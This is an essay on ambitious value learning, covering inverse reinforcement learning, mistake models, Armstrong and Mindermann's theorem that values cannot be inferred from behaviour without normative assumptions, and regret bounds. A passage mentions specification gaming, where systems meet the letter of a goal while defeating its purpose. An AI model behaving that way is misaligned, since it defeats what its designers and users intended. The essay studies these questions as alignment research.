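# The case against ambitious value learning: why a learned utility function fails when it is maximized

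## The proposal to learn a complete utility function and maximize it

Ambitious value learning is a proposal in AI safety research for giving a very capable AI system its goal. The system infers the goal from observing what people do, instead of having someone write it down. The goal takes the form of a utility function, a rule that scores every possible course of events by how good it is in human terms. The system then chooses the actions it expects to score highest. The proposal is ambitious because the inferred function has to be safe to maximize in any situation, including ones no human has yet faced.

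Critics reply that this probably cannot work and that researchers should aim at something else. An observer can infer people's values from their behavior only by assuming something about how people make mistakes. The available assumptions are wrong in places, so the inferred utility function will be too. A powerful maximizer makes the problem worse, since the outcomes it ranks highest may rank there because of these errors.

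The main source for this case is *Value Learning*, a sequence of eighteen posts on the AI Alignment Forum, a website where safety researchers publish and discuss their work. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, edited the sequence and wrote much of it. It ran from about early November 2018, when Shah (2018) reported the forum's official launch in *Alignment Newsletter #31*, to February 2019. Four of the six posts in its first part are older. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, wrote *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* in 2015. Stuart Armstrong published his argument that an observer can assign humans any values at all in October 2017. The other two posts concern misspecification, which occurs when the true process lies outside the set of models an observer considers. Jacob Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* discusses it for machine learning in general,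 and Steinhardt and Owain Evans applied it to the inference of human values in 2017.

### Utility, policy and regret

A commuter chooses each morning between her bicycle and the bus. Cycling in dry weather is worth 10 points to her, cycling in the rain 0, and taking the bus 6 in any weather. A reward function assigns points to each step in this way. A utility function assigns one number to a whole history, such as a month or a lifetime of mornings. That number is often the sum of the rewards, but it need not be. If the commuter minds the bus only after a week of taking nothing else, rewards based only on weather and vehicle cannot reflect this. In *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018), Shah treats utility and reward functions as interchangeable provided that both may depend on history. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to collect reward,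 rewards typically depend on the current state alone.

A policy is a complete description of what an agent does in each situation. "Cycle if the chance of rain is below 40 percent, otherwise take the bus" is a policy for the commuter, and with these numbers it is her best one. If the chance of rain is p, cycling earns her 10(1 − p) on average, which exceeds 6 exactly when p is below 0.4. An agent that picks the policy with the highest average of this sort is an expected-utility maximizer. For a policy π and a utility function U, the quantity it maximizes is

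EU(π) = Σ P(h | π) · U(h),

where the sum runs over all histories h and P(h | π) is the chance that following π produces h.

Regret is the value lost by following a given policy instead of the best one. Suppose half the mornings have a 30 percent chance of rain and half have a 60 percent chance. The best policy earns 7 points on the first kind of morning and 6 on the second, or 6.5 on average. Always taking the bus earns 6, so its regret is 0.5 points per morning.

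A value learning system picks the policy π̂ that scores best on the learned utility, but the true utility determines how good the result is for people. The regret that matters is therefore EU(π*) − EU(π̂), where both terms are computed from the true utility and π* is the best policy under it. A booking system that has wrongly concluded that the commuter dislikes cycling will put her on the bus every day, and she loses her half point. The loss stays small because there are only two vehicles to choose from. Ambitious value learning would give the choice to a system with vastly more options, and the dispute is over whether regret can stay small there.

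### Inferring a reward function from behavior

The standard technique is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which looks for the reward function behind a given behavior. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000. It is called "inverse" because ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for good behavior.

In the procedure Steinhardt and Evans describe, an observer first models the agent's world with a set of states S, a set of actions A and a transition function T(s′ | s, a), which is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. For a car, the states are its possible locations and orientations, the actions are the control signals, and T is a model of how the car moves. Together these form a Markov decision process without a reward function. The observer then records a trajectory, which is a list of state-action pairs (s₀, a₀), (s₁,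 a₁) and so on. For the car, these pairs are an expert driver's positions and how the driver used the steering wheel and brake at each one. From the trajectory, the observer has to infer a reward function R that explains the agent's choices.

Many reward functions will fit, so the usual treatment is probabilistic:

P(R | data) ∝ P(R) · ∏ P(aᵢ | sᵢ, R).

On the right, P(R) is the prior, the plausibility of a reward function before any observation. Each factor in the product is the probability that an agent pursuing R would have taken the action observed in that state. Multiplying the prior by these factors and rescaling gives the plausibility of R after the data. This takes a lot of computation because the observer must solve a reinforcement learning problem for every candidate R to work out how an agent pursuing it would behave, so most work in the field uses approximations.

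The factors P(aᵢ | sᵢ, R) also contain a mistake model, the assumed link between what a person values and what the person does. If the observer assumed flawless choice, a single slip would rule out the true reward function for good. The common remedy is Boltzmann rationality, also called softmax noise:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, a)).

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect after taking action a in state s and choosing well from then on. The parameter β measures how reliably the agent picks the better action. At β = 0, every action is equally likely, so the agent's behavior gives no information about its values. When β is large, the agent almost always picks the best action. In between, the agent errs at random, but errors that lose more reward are rarer.

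What an observer infers from the commuter's choice depends heavily on β. Suppose the observer starts with two equally likely hypotheses. On the first, she likes cycling, with the points given above. On the second, she dislikes it, and a dry ride is worth only 4. The chance of rain is 30 percent, so cycling is worth 7 on the first hypothesis and 2.8 on the second, while the bus is worth 6 on both. She takes the bus. With β = 1, she would do this 27 percent of the time if she likes cycling and 96 percent of the time if she dislikes it, so the probability that she dislikes cycling rises from 50 to 78 percent. With β = 0.1 it would rise only to 55 percent, and with β = 5 to 99 percent. The observer must either assume a fixed value for β or treat it as another unknown with its own prior.

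After three such mornings at β = 1, the observer is 98 percent confident. If her bicycle was at the repair shop on those days, the observer is now nearly certain of something false, because the model allows for random mistakes but not for a missing bicycle.

IRL attracted safety researchers partly because data for it is so plentiful. It might learn from any record of human behavior, whereas supervised learning needs examples that people have labeled. Steinhardt and Evans mention Facebook's logs, with trillions of data points, along with YouTube videos, history books and literature. They name Russell as the most notable advocate of using IRL to learn human values, and they call the approach promising. They also point out that the formalism fits a driver parking a car much better than it fits a video of two pilots. The video shows only part of the situation and often jumps forward in time,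 and someone must first decide what counts as an action.

Some IRL research aims to imitate an expert rather than learn values. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) distinguishes this use, in which the inferred preferences need not be the real ones as long as the system reproduces the expert's behavior. But imitation is limited by the expert's skill. If the commuter misreads forecasts and gets soaked every week, a good imitator gets soaked with her. A system that knew what she cared about and had a better weather model would keep her dry. According to *What is ambitious value learning?*, the point of learning a utility function that captures what humans care about is that a more capable optimizer could then do better for people than they could do for themselves.

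Christiano pointed out in 2015 that a perfectly accurate model of a person yields only a perfect mimic of that person. Any improvement on human choices has to come from the mistake model, which separates the behavior the system should follow from the errors it should discard. The mistake model is therefore central to the design of a system meant to outperform its teachers, but much IRL work models mistakes simply as random noise.

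Christiano's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* describes a spectrum of value learning. At the ambitious end, a system learns a person's preferences over very long-term outcomes. It could go on pursuing that person's goals if they died tomorrow, and if humanity disappeared, it could rebuild the kind of civilization that people would have wanted. Over months and years, it might pursue quite different subgoals from the person's own because it predicted that these would better achieve what the person really wants. At the narrow end, a system learns only the person's immediate subgoals, such as scheduling an appointment.

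### Why the proposal looked necessary

A system with that much license is an odd thing to want, and its supporters did not choose it for its charm. Many of them thought that there was no alternative. Shah closed *Value Learning* in February 2019 by restating the reasoning in four steps:

1. People should not be able to exploit an agent that is much more intelligent than they are. If they could find a weakness, the agent could find it too and repair it.
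2. An agent that nobody can exploit must be an expected-utility maximizer, so a superintelligent system will look like one to its makers.
3. Even a slightly wrong utility function can lead to catastrophe when a system maximizes it, because of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops tracking what it stood for once someone optimizes it.
4. Human values are complex and fragile, so the right utility function is hard to get.

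If all four hold, mathematics determines everything about a superintelligent system except its utility function. The designers can influence only that function, so making the system safe depends entirely on getting it right.

The case for the second step starts with consistent preferences. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each swap it likes. A trader can lead it around the circle forever, collecting three pennies a lap. An agent with consistent preferences can't be exploited this way. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem in decision theory shows that if an agent's preferences among gambles satisfy a short list of consistency conditions, the agent chooses as though it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function. In *What is ambitious value learning?* Shah names this theorem as a common justification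 for modeling an AI system as a utility maximizer. He also names AIXI, a mathematical idealization of a perfectly general learning agent with unlimited computing power. Shah doesn't defend the model there but assumes it to see where it leads. He considers the second step true but empty, which matters later for the turn to narrower aims.

The third and fourth steps explain why the proposal is to *learn* the function. When designers write goals by hand, their systems often satisfy the letter of a goal but defeat its purpose, a failure known as specification gaming. Machine learning is good at finding the right hypothesis in an enormous space when it has enough data. The hope was that it would learn values as it had learned to recognize images, another task for which nobody could write down the rule.

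A commenter on Shah's post doubted that learning escapes the problem. Learning is supposed to leave designers much less to get wrong because, even if human values are complex, an instruction to find them in the record of human behavior is short. The commenter replied that the instruction is long, because it has to specify what counts as the human, what to do when a person's choices conflict, and which of the many goals consistent with those choices is the real one. Looking inside the brain does not help without a rule for interpreting what one finds there. Someone must supply each of these answers, and a maximizer will exploit an error in any of them just as it would exploit an error in a handwritten goal. Shah answered that the next four posts made almost exactly these points.

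### What the definition grants

Shah presents ambitious value learning as a candidate solution to what he calls the specification problem, which is to *define* the behavior that people would want from an AI system. A definition can count as a solution even if the behavior is hopelessly impractical to compute, so *What is ambitious value learning?* assumes unlimited computing power and unlimited data. Shah confirmed in the comments that "unlimited data" lets the observer place a person in an arbitrarily complicated simulated environment, with false memories of the life that led there, and record what the person does. The commuter's observer could watch her choose in every kind of weather, in every city and after every possible upbringing.

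Christiano's "easy goal inference problem" is the same problem under another name, as Shah told a reader. Christiano assumes that the observer has unlimited computation and the complete human policy, a table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. In 2015 he thought the problem was wide open, and very hard even when the person makes simple decisions in a toy universe.

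With these assumptions, Shah sets aside several difficulties that any real system would face. The system might act on its utility function before it had finished learning. Distributional shift might make a function fitted to familiar situations give nonsense in new ones. Training might also stop at a local minimum, a solution that no small change improves although a much better one exists elsewhere, and the search for the best actions could get stuck in the same way.

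Assuming all the data and computing power the proposal could need strengthens the case against it, because it rules out the usual answer to an objection in machine learning, that more data or a larger computer will solve the problem. Any obstacle that remains must lie in the step from behavior to values. Armstrong's impossibility argument describes such an obstacle, since it starts from an observer who already knows the whole human policy.

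Some of the other evidence is weaker because it counts only against building such a system with foreseeable technology, and doesn't address whether one could work in principle. For example, Steinhardt and Evans worry that companies hold short snapshots of many people but seldom a long record of any one person. Shah notes that an observer with a person's full policy would not have that problem.

One commenter also doubted that the idealized setting makes sense, arguing that a person with a different past is a different person with different values, so choices collected from thousands of simulated lives would not form one consistent utility function. Shah said he did not plan to tackle this. He suggested keeping the person's real memories and starting every simulation from the present, but accepted that anyone who takes the worry seriously has good reason to give up the whole framework, along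 with every other scheme in which an AI system optimizes expected utility.

Others say that humans have no true utility function to find, because humans contradict themselves. Shah answered that one could in theory rank all possible sequences of actions, take the best, and construct a utility function for which that sequence is optimal. Such a function exists as long as the ranking does. A reader objected that the ranking would involve many difficult judgment calls, and that each could be wrong by a standard nobody can properly describe. Shah agreed that he was speaking normatively, and held that there is in principle a best way to make those calls. Even if he is right, the construction takes the ranking as given, and an observer who has only a record of what people do would still need a way to work out the ranking.

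## Why behavior alone cannot separate values from mistakes

Suppose a man eats a slice of cake every evening, and an observer has a complete table of what he would do in any situation, as in Christiano's easy goal inference problem. The table covers what he would do if the fridge were empty or his doctor had just called. It also covers what he would say if a friend asked whether he was happy with the habit, since his answer is behavior too. The observer can predict him without error but still has to work out whether he wants the cake.

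A system that only copied the table would serve cake every evening. To do better, it has to distinguish the choices that reflect his values from those that are mistakes. If the cake is one of the pleasures of his day, the system should find him a better bakery, but if it is a lapse he regrets by morning, the system should perhaps stop buying it. The table fits both readings because it doesn't record which choices were mistakes.

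Machine learning can't identify which human choices are mistakes in the usual way. Training improves a model by comparing its predictions with data, and two models that disagree only about which choices are mistakes make the same predictions. Christiano expected ordinary AI progress to produce systems that predict human behavior and imitate experts well, and asked what else a safe system would need. He doubted that a model of how people depart from rationality would be any easier to write down than a complete model of their behavior. He also didn't count on science to settle the matter, because the most principled answer to what the human brain optimizes is probably something like reproductive success, which isn't the answer we want, and cognitive scientists may well conclude that the question was never well defined. He did think simple error models are good enough in narrow domains such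 as driving from one place to another, where people behave almost rationally.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that Christiano's problem cannot be solved without assumptions about human rationality. Their paper, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, appeared at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2018.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann work in the usual setting of inverse reinforcement learning and describe a person as a pair (p, R). The reward function R gives every action in every state a number between −1 and 1. The planner p is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. It plays the part of the mistake model and contains all of the person's skill, ignorance and bias. A pair is compatible with an observed policy π if

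p(R) = π.

The observer must split the known policy π into a planner and a reward function. For simplicity, the policies are deterministic and depend only on the current state. This loses little generality, since a state can include the whole history up to that point.

A planner specifies what the person would do under *every* reward function, but the observer sees only one of its outputs. Nobody can give the cake eater different desires and watch what he does. Almost all of p is therefore unobserved, which makes the first theorem easy to prove.

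*Theorem 1.* For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. For every planner p and every policy π that p can produce, there is a reward function R such that p(R) = π.

*Proof.* For the first part, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π. The second part restates what it means for p to be able to produce π.

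The paper calls its proof trivial, but the consequence is severe. Complete knowledge of a person's behavior rules out no reward function, and it rules out a planner only if that planner could never have produced the behavior.

The same gap appears in the probabilistic version of inverse reinforcement learning, where the observer needs P(π | R), the probability of the behavior given the values. This probability is a sum over planners:

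P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) · P(p).

Without a prior P(p) over planners, the sum cannot be calculated. The observer could draw conclusions from the commuter's bus ride only because assuming Boltzmann rationality put all the probability on one family of planners. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's is-ought problem, the claim that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. They treat the person's behavior as the "is" and the reward function as the "ought".

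### Three explanations of a cake habit

Theorem 1 says that bad explanations exist. The paper also constructs three of them, which the authors call degenerate, for any policy whatever.

The indifferent planner p_π returns the policy π for every reward function. The pair of p_π and the reward function 0, which gives every action zero points, describes a person who wants nothing and acts by reflex.

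The greedy planner p_g takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, so p_g(R)(s) is the action a that maximizes R(s, a). To reproduce the policy π with this planner, let R_π(s, a) be 1 if a is the action that π prescribes in state s, and 0 otherwise. The greedy planner then picks the prescribed action in every state, so p_g(R_π) = π.

For the remaining pair, define the negative of a planner by (−p)(R) = p(−R). The anti-greedy planner −p_g takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. Given −R_π, it behaves just as the greedy planner does given R_π, because the two minus signs cancel:

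(−p_g)(−R_π) = p_g(R_π) = π.

With only two actions each evening, the three pairs look like this for the cake eater.

| Explanation | Planner | Reward for eating | Reward for skipping | What a system maximizing the reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He loves cake and takes what he likes | Greedy | 1 | 0 | Keep the cake coming |
| He hates cake and always picks what he likes least | Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | Get rid of the cake |
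| He eats by reflex and cares about nothing | Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Anything at all |

All three predict that he will eat cake tomorrow and every evening after that. So does the explanation his friends would give: he enjoys the taste, cares more about his health, and gives in when he is tired. This is the intended pair, because it matches human judgments about what he wants and when he makes mistakes. A system acting on it might suggest smaller slices or keep fruit in the house.

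The explanation that he hates cake is absurd, because a man would need remarkable discipline to choose the worst option every time. But the observer bases this judgment on prior beliefs about what people are like, not on the man's observed choices.

The explanation that he loves cake relies on a reward function, R_π, that restates his policy as a list of scores and has nothing to do with taste. If he takes fruit on Sundays because his sister visits, R_π gives its one point to fruit on Sundays and to cake on the other days. A system that maximized R_π could at best ensure that the man did what he was going to do anyway, so this pair leads back to imitation.

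### Why more observation does not help

Researchers knew long before 2017 that many reward functions fit the same behavior. Doubling every reward, or adding a constant to all of them, changes no choice. A less obvious case, which *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out, is called shaping. Attach any number Φ(s) to each state and add

Φ(s) − γ · E[Φ(s′)]

to the reward for each action, where s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor, the weight the agent puts on the next step relative to the present one. It is as though the man received a bonus in each room of his house and paid back the expected bonus of the next. Over time the payments cancel, except for the bonus of the room he started in, which he gets whatever he does. His choices stay the same, and no amount of data will tell the two reward functions apart.

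This ambiguity remains even if the observer knows exactly how the agent turns rewards into choices. It does little harm while the environment stays the same, because the reward functions that fit the agent's behavior agree on which behavior is best. Economists have the same problem in dynamic discrete choice, which infers preferences from sequences of decisions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the two literatures. Reward functions that fit the same behavior can lead to different behavior once the environment changes, although some classes of prediction still hold. Observing an optimal agent in a wide enough range of environments removes the part of the ambiguity that matters.

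Irrationality adds an ambiguity that new environments may not remove. If the observer follows the man to a wedding, a hospital and a cake shop in Vienna, the greedy, anti-greedy and indifferent explanations will all fit his behavior in each place, because each was built from his complete policy. The reward functions also no longer agree on what is best, since the greedy and anti-greedy explanations rank his options in opposite orders.

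A recent paper finds a similar problem in the data that developers use to train chatbots, where human raters compare two answers and pick the better one. The usual model takes a near-even split of votes as a sign that the answers are about equally good. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, instead writes the log-odds of a vote as

η + β · Δ,

where Δ is the real difference in quality, β is how much attention the raters give to that difference, and η is a default such as a liking for familiar formats. Suppose that η is zero and 55 percent of raters prefer one answer, which corresponds to log-odds of about 0.2. Attentive raters (β = 1) who see a small difference (Δ = 0.2) would vote this way, and so would distracted raters (β = 0.1) facing a difference ten times as large. The distracted raters may be missing a subtle falsehood in a fluent answer. Xing proves that votes alone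 do not in general separate quality, attention and defaults, and that collecting more votes or fitting a richer model does not change this. The mistakes are much tamer here than those in Theorem 1, since attention can't turn negative in this model and no rater perversely votes for the worse answer. The values still cannot be recovered from the choices without further assumptions.

### The half-maximal regret bound

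A system that cannot learn the reward function might still look for a policy that does tolerably well under all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann show how little it can guarantee, using a 2017 result by Tom Everitt and colleagues on agents whose reward signal is corrupt. Write Reg(π, R) for the regret of the system's policy π when R is the true reward function. Then for every π,

max Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ · max Reg(π′, R),

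where the maximum on the left runs over all reward functions and the one on the right over all reward functions and all policies π′. Whatever the system does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the worst regret possible.

A short argument shows why. Take any R together with its negative. A policy that earns V points under R earns −V under −R, so the regrets of a single policy under the two add up to a fixed sum:

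Reg(π, R) + Reg(π, −R) = (best value under R) − (worst value under R).

For the R that makes the difference on the right largest, that difference is the worst regret possible. If two numbers add up to it, one of them must be at least half of it.

Suppose the man gets 1 point for every evening with cake and −1 for every evening without, or else the reverse. A system that always serves cake could lose 2 points per evening relative to the best schedule, which is the largest possible regret. A system that serves cake every other evening loses an average of 1 point per evening in either case, and no schedule has a better worst case.

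The bound concerns worst cases over *all* reward functions, including ones no human has ever had. It does not measure how likely a large regret is, and an observer with a sensible prior over reward functions may expect a small one. The bound is also relative to the worst a system can do, and half of that is not much for a kitchen assistant but might be everything people care about for a system running an economy. The paper's introduction calls the potential regret "near-maximal", which is somewhat stronger than what the theorem proves.

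The regret bound was also the least original part of the paper. In the published reviews, a NIPS 2018 reviewer pointed out that Everitt and colleagues had already proved the theorem. The reviewer suggested that the paper emphasize another claim, that preferring simple explanations does not solve the problem.

### Why simplicity does not pick out the right pair

Theorem 1 is one of the No Free Lunch theorems, which show that no method of learning works without assumptions about the world. Few researchers worry about these theorems, because they can usually get around them with a mild assumption, Occam's razor, which holds that simpler hypotheses are more likely. An observer who has seen the sun rise ten thousand times can't logically rule out an exception tomorrow, but the hypothesis that includes the exception is longer and therefore less likely. One might hope that Occam's razor would also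 let us reject the explanation that the man hates cake and perversely eats it.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. They compare the complexity of every compatible pair with that of the policy itself.

No compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy, because adding a line that applies p to R turns a program for p and R into a program for π. If the shortest program for the man's policy takes ten million bits and the added line takes a hundred, every compatible pair needs at least 9,999,900 bits.

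The degenerate pairs are hardly longer than the policy. The indifferent planner is the program for π plus an instruction to ignore the reward. R_π is the program for π plus an instruction to run it and output 1 if the action matches. The greedy planner is a short loop that checks each action and keeps the best so far. If each addition also adds about a hundred bits, the degenerate pairs are around 10,000,100 bits long, within a couple of hundred bits of the minimum.

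The other half of the argument is that if the intended pair (p, R) is compatible with π, so is (−p, −R), which takes only two more minus signs to write down. Even if an observer found the intended pair, this almost equally simple pair would fit the behavior just as well while marking all the good outcomes as bad. A system that maximized −R would seek the outcomes that R ranks lowest.

All of this depends on the programming language. One could design a language where the single symbol 0 stands for the intended pair and every other pair takes millions of symbols. Switching languages changes the length of the shortest program for any pair by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. The paper therefore restricts its claim to "reasonable" languages, meaning those where the operations that build the degenerate pairs take only a few extra bits. Ordinary programming languages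 seem to qualify, but researchers have no agreed general definition of a reasonable language, as the paper acknowledges.

Other measures of simplicity fare no better:

- Counting running time as well as length does not exclude the indifferent planner, which takes about as long to run as the policy. The greedy planner is slower, because it has to evaluate R_π once for every action. A small change removes most of the difference, provided that the planner can inspect the program for the reward function: when it recognizes R_π, it runs the policy once and copies the answer.
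- Penalizing only complicated rewards favors the indifferent planner, whose reward is zero. Penalizing only complicated planners favors the greedy and anti-greedy ones.
- Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes all three pairs but lets in mixtures of them. The man might eat by reflex on even-numbered days and out of love for cake on odd-numbered days.

When Shah included Armstrong's version of the argument in *Value Learning*, he cautioned that machine learning engineers don't compute Kolmogorov complexity but use regularization, a set of techniques that penalize complicated models. The proof does not clearly apply to all of these techniques, but Shah took it as suggestive evidence that regularization would fail too.

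### Is the intended pair more complex?

The argument so far shows that bad pairs are nearly as simple as possible, but it doesn't show that the intended pair is any more complicated. The paper offers only informal arguments for that claim and labels it a conjecture.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the intended pair of planner and reward function contains a vast amount of detail about human bias. In one experiment, people were willing to pay different amounts for goods depending on the last digits of their social security numbers. A planner that models this bias has to include the size of the effect, why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how it differs from one person to the next. The intended pair also lets one calculate how far the person falls short of the best policy in every state. This calculation is trivial for the degenerate pairs, because the greedy and indifferent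 planners never fall short and the anti-greedy planner falls short by one point at every step.

The paper also argues that much of this detail is not in the policy. People disagree about what counts as rational. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviors in systematically different ways. In a 1974 experiment on a standard puzzle about gambles, people disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Anyone who splits a policy into values and mistakes therefore brings in assumptions from their own background. The paper notes that people have thought about human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple rule for making the split.

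Daniel Kokotajlo replied in 2019 that none of this shows the intended pair to be more complex than the degenerate ones. To show what the paper had not ruled out, he proposed a hypothesis he did not himself believe, that the intended pair is the shortest way to generate the policy. The indifferent planner contains a program for π, and if the hypothesis is true, the shortest such program is "apply p to R". The reflex explanation of the cake habit would then contain the whole intended explanation, plus a few lines that discard the man's desires. A search that tried programs from shortest to longest would reach the intended pair first.

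Kokotajlo argued that the paper's informal arguments do not refute this hypothesis. The intended pair can be enormously complex and still be the shortest way to generate a policy that is itself enormously complex. The pair contains more information than the policy, but this proves nothing, because every way of generating the policy does. People have long failed to find a simple rule, but physicists have not found a complete theory of the universe either, and few people conclude that simplicity is no guide in physics. Kokotajlo thought the whole argument would apply equally well to physics. For example, one can split the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions, and a degenerate split has empty initial conditions and a single law listing everything that happens.

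Commenters answered that physicists mostly want predictions, and a degenerate split predicts perfectly well. They said it does harm only when someone uses one half alone, as a value learner does with R. Kokotajlo replied that scientists also use one half alone whenever they ask what would have happened under different conditions. If the law simply lists the events that occurred, it implies that publishing the nuclear launch codes online would have changed nothing.

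Armstrong agreed that there was much stronger formal support for the claim that the degenerate pairs are simple than for the claim that the intended pair is complex. He then tried to strengthen the second claim by comparing programs to compressed files. A file that unpacks into the policy plus a large and partly independent picture of human biases has to be bigger than a file that unpacks into the policy alone. Kokotajlo objected that this assumes what Armstrong needed to prove, since on Kokotajlo's hypothesis the biases are not independent of the shortest program for the policy. Armstrong accepted that there might be some simple way to construct the biases from the policy, but he said that someone would have to show it and that nobody having found one was evidence against it.

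That last piece of evidence seems weak, because a simple route from behavior to biases might exist without philosophers or economists having any chance of finding it. "Find the shortest program that generates this policy and read off its parts" is a very short instruction, but nobody could ever carry it out. A better reason to doubt the hypothesis came up in the discussion. One commenter would have been astonished to learn that people have a reward function in their heads that drives what they do. Kokotajlo also expected the shortest account of a brain to have many components, with no clean division into a planner and a reward. People would then have to argue about which components an AI system should respect and which it should improve on. If they are right, Occam's razor would find the mechanism without settling the question about values. This argument comes from psychology, not from the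 paper's theorems.

One of the NIPS reviewers noticed the same gap before publication. The submitted version derived its main result from an assumption that human biases are complex even given the policy, and the reviewer called the assumption strong and unjustified. The authors' explanation later persuaded the reviewer to raise the score. The final version states the claim as Conjecture 9.

Theorem 1 and the regret bound still hold after this exchange, and so does the claim that the degenerate pairs are within a small distance of the minimum, as long as the language is reasonable. But the claim that the intended pair is further away has not been proven, and the paper's title depends on it.

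The mirror image supports much of the same conclusion without the conjecture, although it too has a limit. Under the usual simplicity prior, each additional bit halves the probability, so if the intended pair were the shortest of all and its negative were ten bits longer, the odds would be about a thousand to one in favor of the right sign. Kokotajlo had something like this in mind when he insisted that similar complexity is not the same complexity. But the ten-bit margin depends on the programming language. Control engineers commonly write goals as quantities to minimize, and in a language built on that convention the reversed pair could be shorter. A margin that can reverse with the choice of language is too unreliable when civilization is at stake.

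### Looking inside the agent

A person's policy does not show how they reach decisions, but an observer with a good enough brain scanner could see this. An appendix to the paper gives an example where this helps. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, kings over tens. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, though he has been betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win a large pot, and have judged from his manner that he has the tens. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation, and calling fits both. If we could read her algorithm and found that it estimates the odds from the cards and calls when they are good, the natural explanation would be that she wants money.

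But the observer can read the algorithm this way only if the part labeled "estimate from cards" does estimate from cards, and brains come without labels. In a later talk, Armstrong drew a simple diagram of an agent in which knowledge and preferences jointly determine action, then erased the labels and showed that the two could be swapped without changing the diagram. Daniel Filan, another AI safety researcher, asked whether a richer notion of preference would help, since people use the word for something more specific than anything in the head that affects decisions. Armstrong agreed that it would. He said that every assumption about internal structure rules out a huge number of possibilities, but that the assumptions he had tried did not rule out nearly enough.

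We can understand an agent's algorithm completely and still not know what it values. Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* describes an agent with two buttons. It presses one repeatedly until an outsider pushes a third button, then presses the other until the outsider pushes again. We could say that the agent values the first button and that the outsider's push overrides its will, as coercive brain surgery would. We could also say that it values the second button and the push frees it from a tiresome obligation, or that it is always rational and the push changes what it enjoys. Since the agent does nothing else, no further fact about it could decide between these interpretations.

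### Normative assumptions

People nevertheless routinely infer each other's values from behavior. They judge that a friend eats too much cake because he is tired, not because he hates himself, and other people mostly agree. Theorem 1 applies to people as well as machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that humans must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior. People don't notice themselves using these assumptions, just as they don't notice how they recognize a face, and the assumptions seem about as hard to write down in code as face recognition.

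Armstrong restates the conclusion in terms of information in a later post, *Preferences and biases, the information argument*. A person's preferences and biases together contain more information than the person's full policy, so the rest has to come from another source. Kokotajlo's objection about information applies to this version too, but Theorem 1 already establishes the need for an outside source without relying on the information argument.

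A reader of *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* thought the assumptions an observer must add to behavior could be small and obvious. That morning he had used a kitchen knife to make a sandwich instead of stabbing himself. A system that assumes he acted sensibly can rule out the reward function on which he wanted to be stabbed, along with a great many like it. Armstrong granted that the degenerate pairs are easy to exclude one at a time, but he worried that many other wrong reward functions are simpler than the right one, so a designer who keeps adding examples to exclude them ends up writing the right one by hand. The reader replied that each test removes whole classes of bad candidates and that what remains must be much safer on average. They did not settle the disagreement, and the theorem doesn't either, because it proves that an observer needs some assumptions but not how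 many.

Existing methods all make such assumptions, whether or not their designers call them normative. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites the theorem to explain why methods that use only behavior rest on strong assumptions about how reward leads to action. Researchers can also fix the values and infer the rest, such as beliefs. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes research that inferred what professional tennis players believe about how their choice of serve affects their chance of winning. This is easier when the researcher can treat the reward as known, which nobody can do for a whole human life.

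Armstrong and Mindermann wrote that their result was "no reason for despair". Noisy rationality is too strong an assumption and simplicity is too weak, but they hoped that some minimal set of assumptions in between would let a system infer everything else from data. In his talk, Armstrong suggested that psychology might supply most of these assumptions. Psychologists have written a great deal about which behaviors are biases, and a system with enough assumptions to use their papers could get the rest from them. He guessed that the first 2 percent of the assumptions would be the hardest.

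The assumptions a designer adds can be wrong. In the discussion of the sandwich, a commenter considered the most natural assumption, that people are at least better than random at getting what they want. Suppose that human actions, for reasons nobody yet understands, are making a terrible future more likely than random actions would. A system that did not revise the assumption would have to infer that people want the terrible future.

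## How a wrong model of human rationality produces wrong values

A designer has to assume something about human error. In a note introducing Steinhardt's post on latent variables, Shah suggests that the designer could write down the best available model of human biases and fix it as its failures are found. The model would be incomplete and partly inaccurate, but it should still do better than assuming that people never err. Its failures may go unnoticed, though, because a model that is wrong about what a person wants can still predict very well what the person does, and a record of behavior lets the designer check only the predictions.

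### Values as a latent variable

A latent variable is a quantity that appears in a model but never in the data. A shop's records show which drinks were on offer and which one a customer bought, but not how much he wanted it. Suppose a model predicts the choice y from the circumstances x by way of a utility z:

P(y | x) = Σ P(z | x) · P(y | x, z),

where the sum runs over all possible utilities. Training adjusts the model until the left side matches the records. It never compares z with anything, because the records contain nothing to compare it with.

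A model is well-specified if some setting of its parameters reproduces the true distribution of the observations. With enough data and under a few technical conditions, the setting that predicts best is then also the true one, so it gives the correct utilities as well as accurate predictions. If the model is misspecified, the setting that predicts best may give the wrong utilities, and Steinhardt describes calling z "the utility function" in that case as a "notational sleight of hand".

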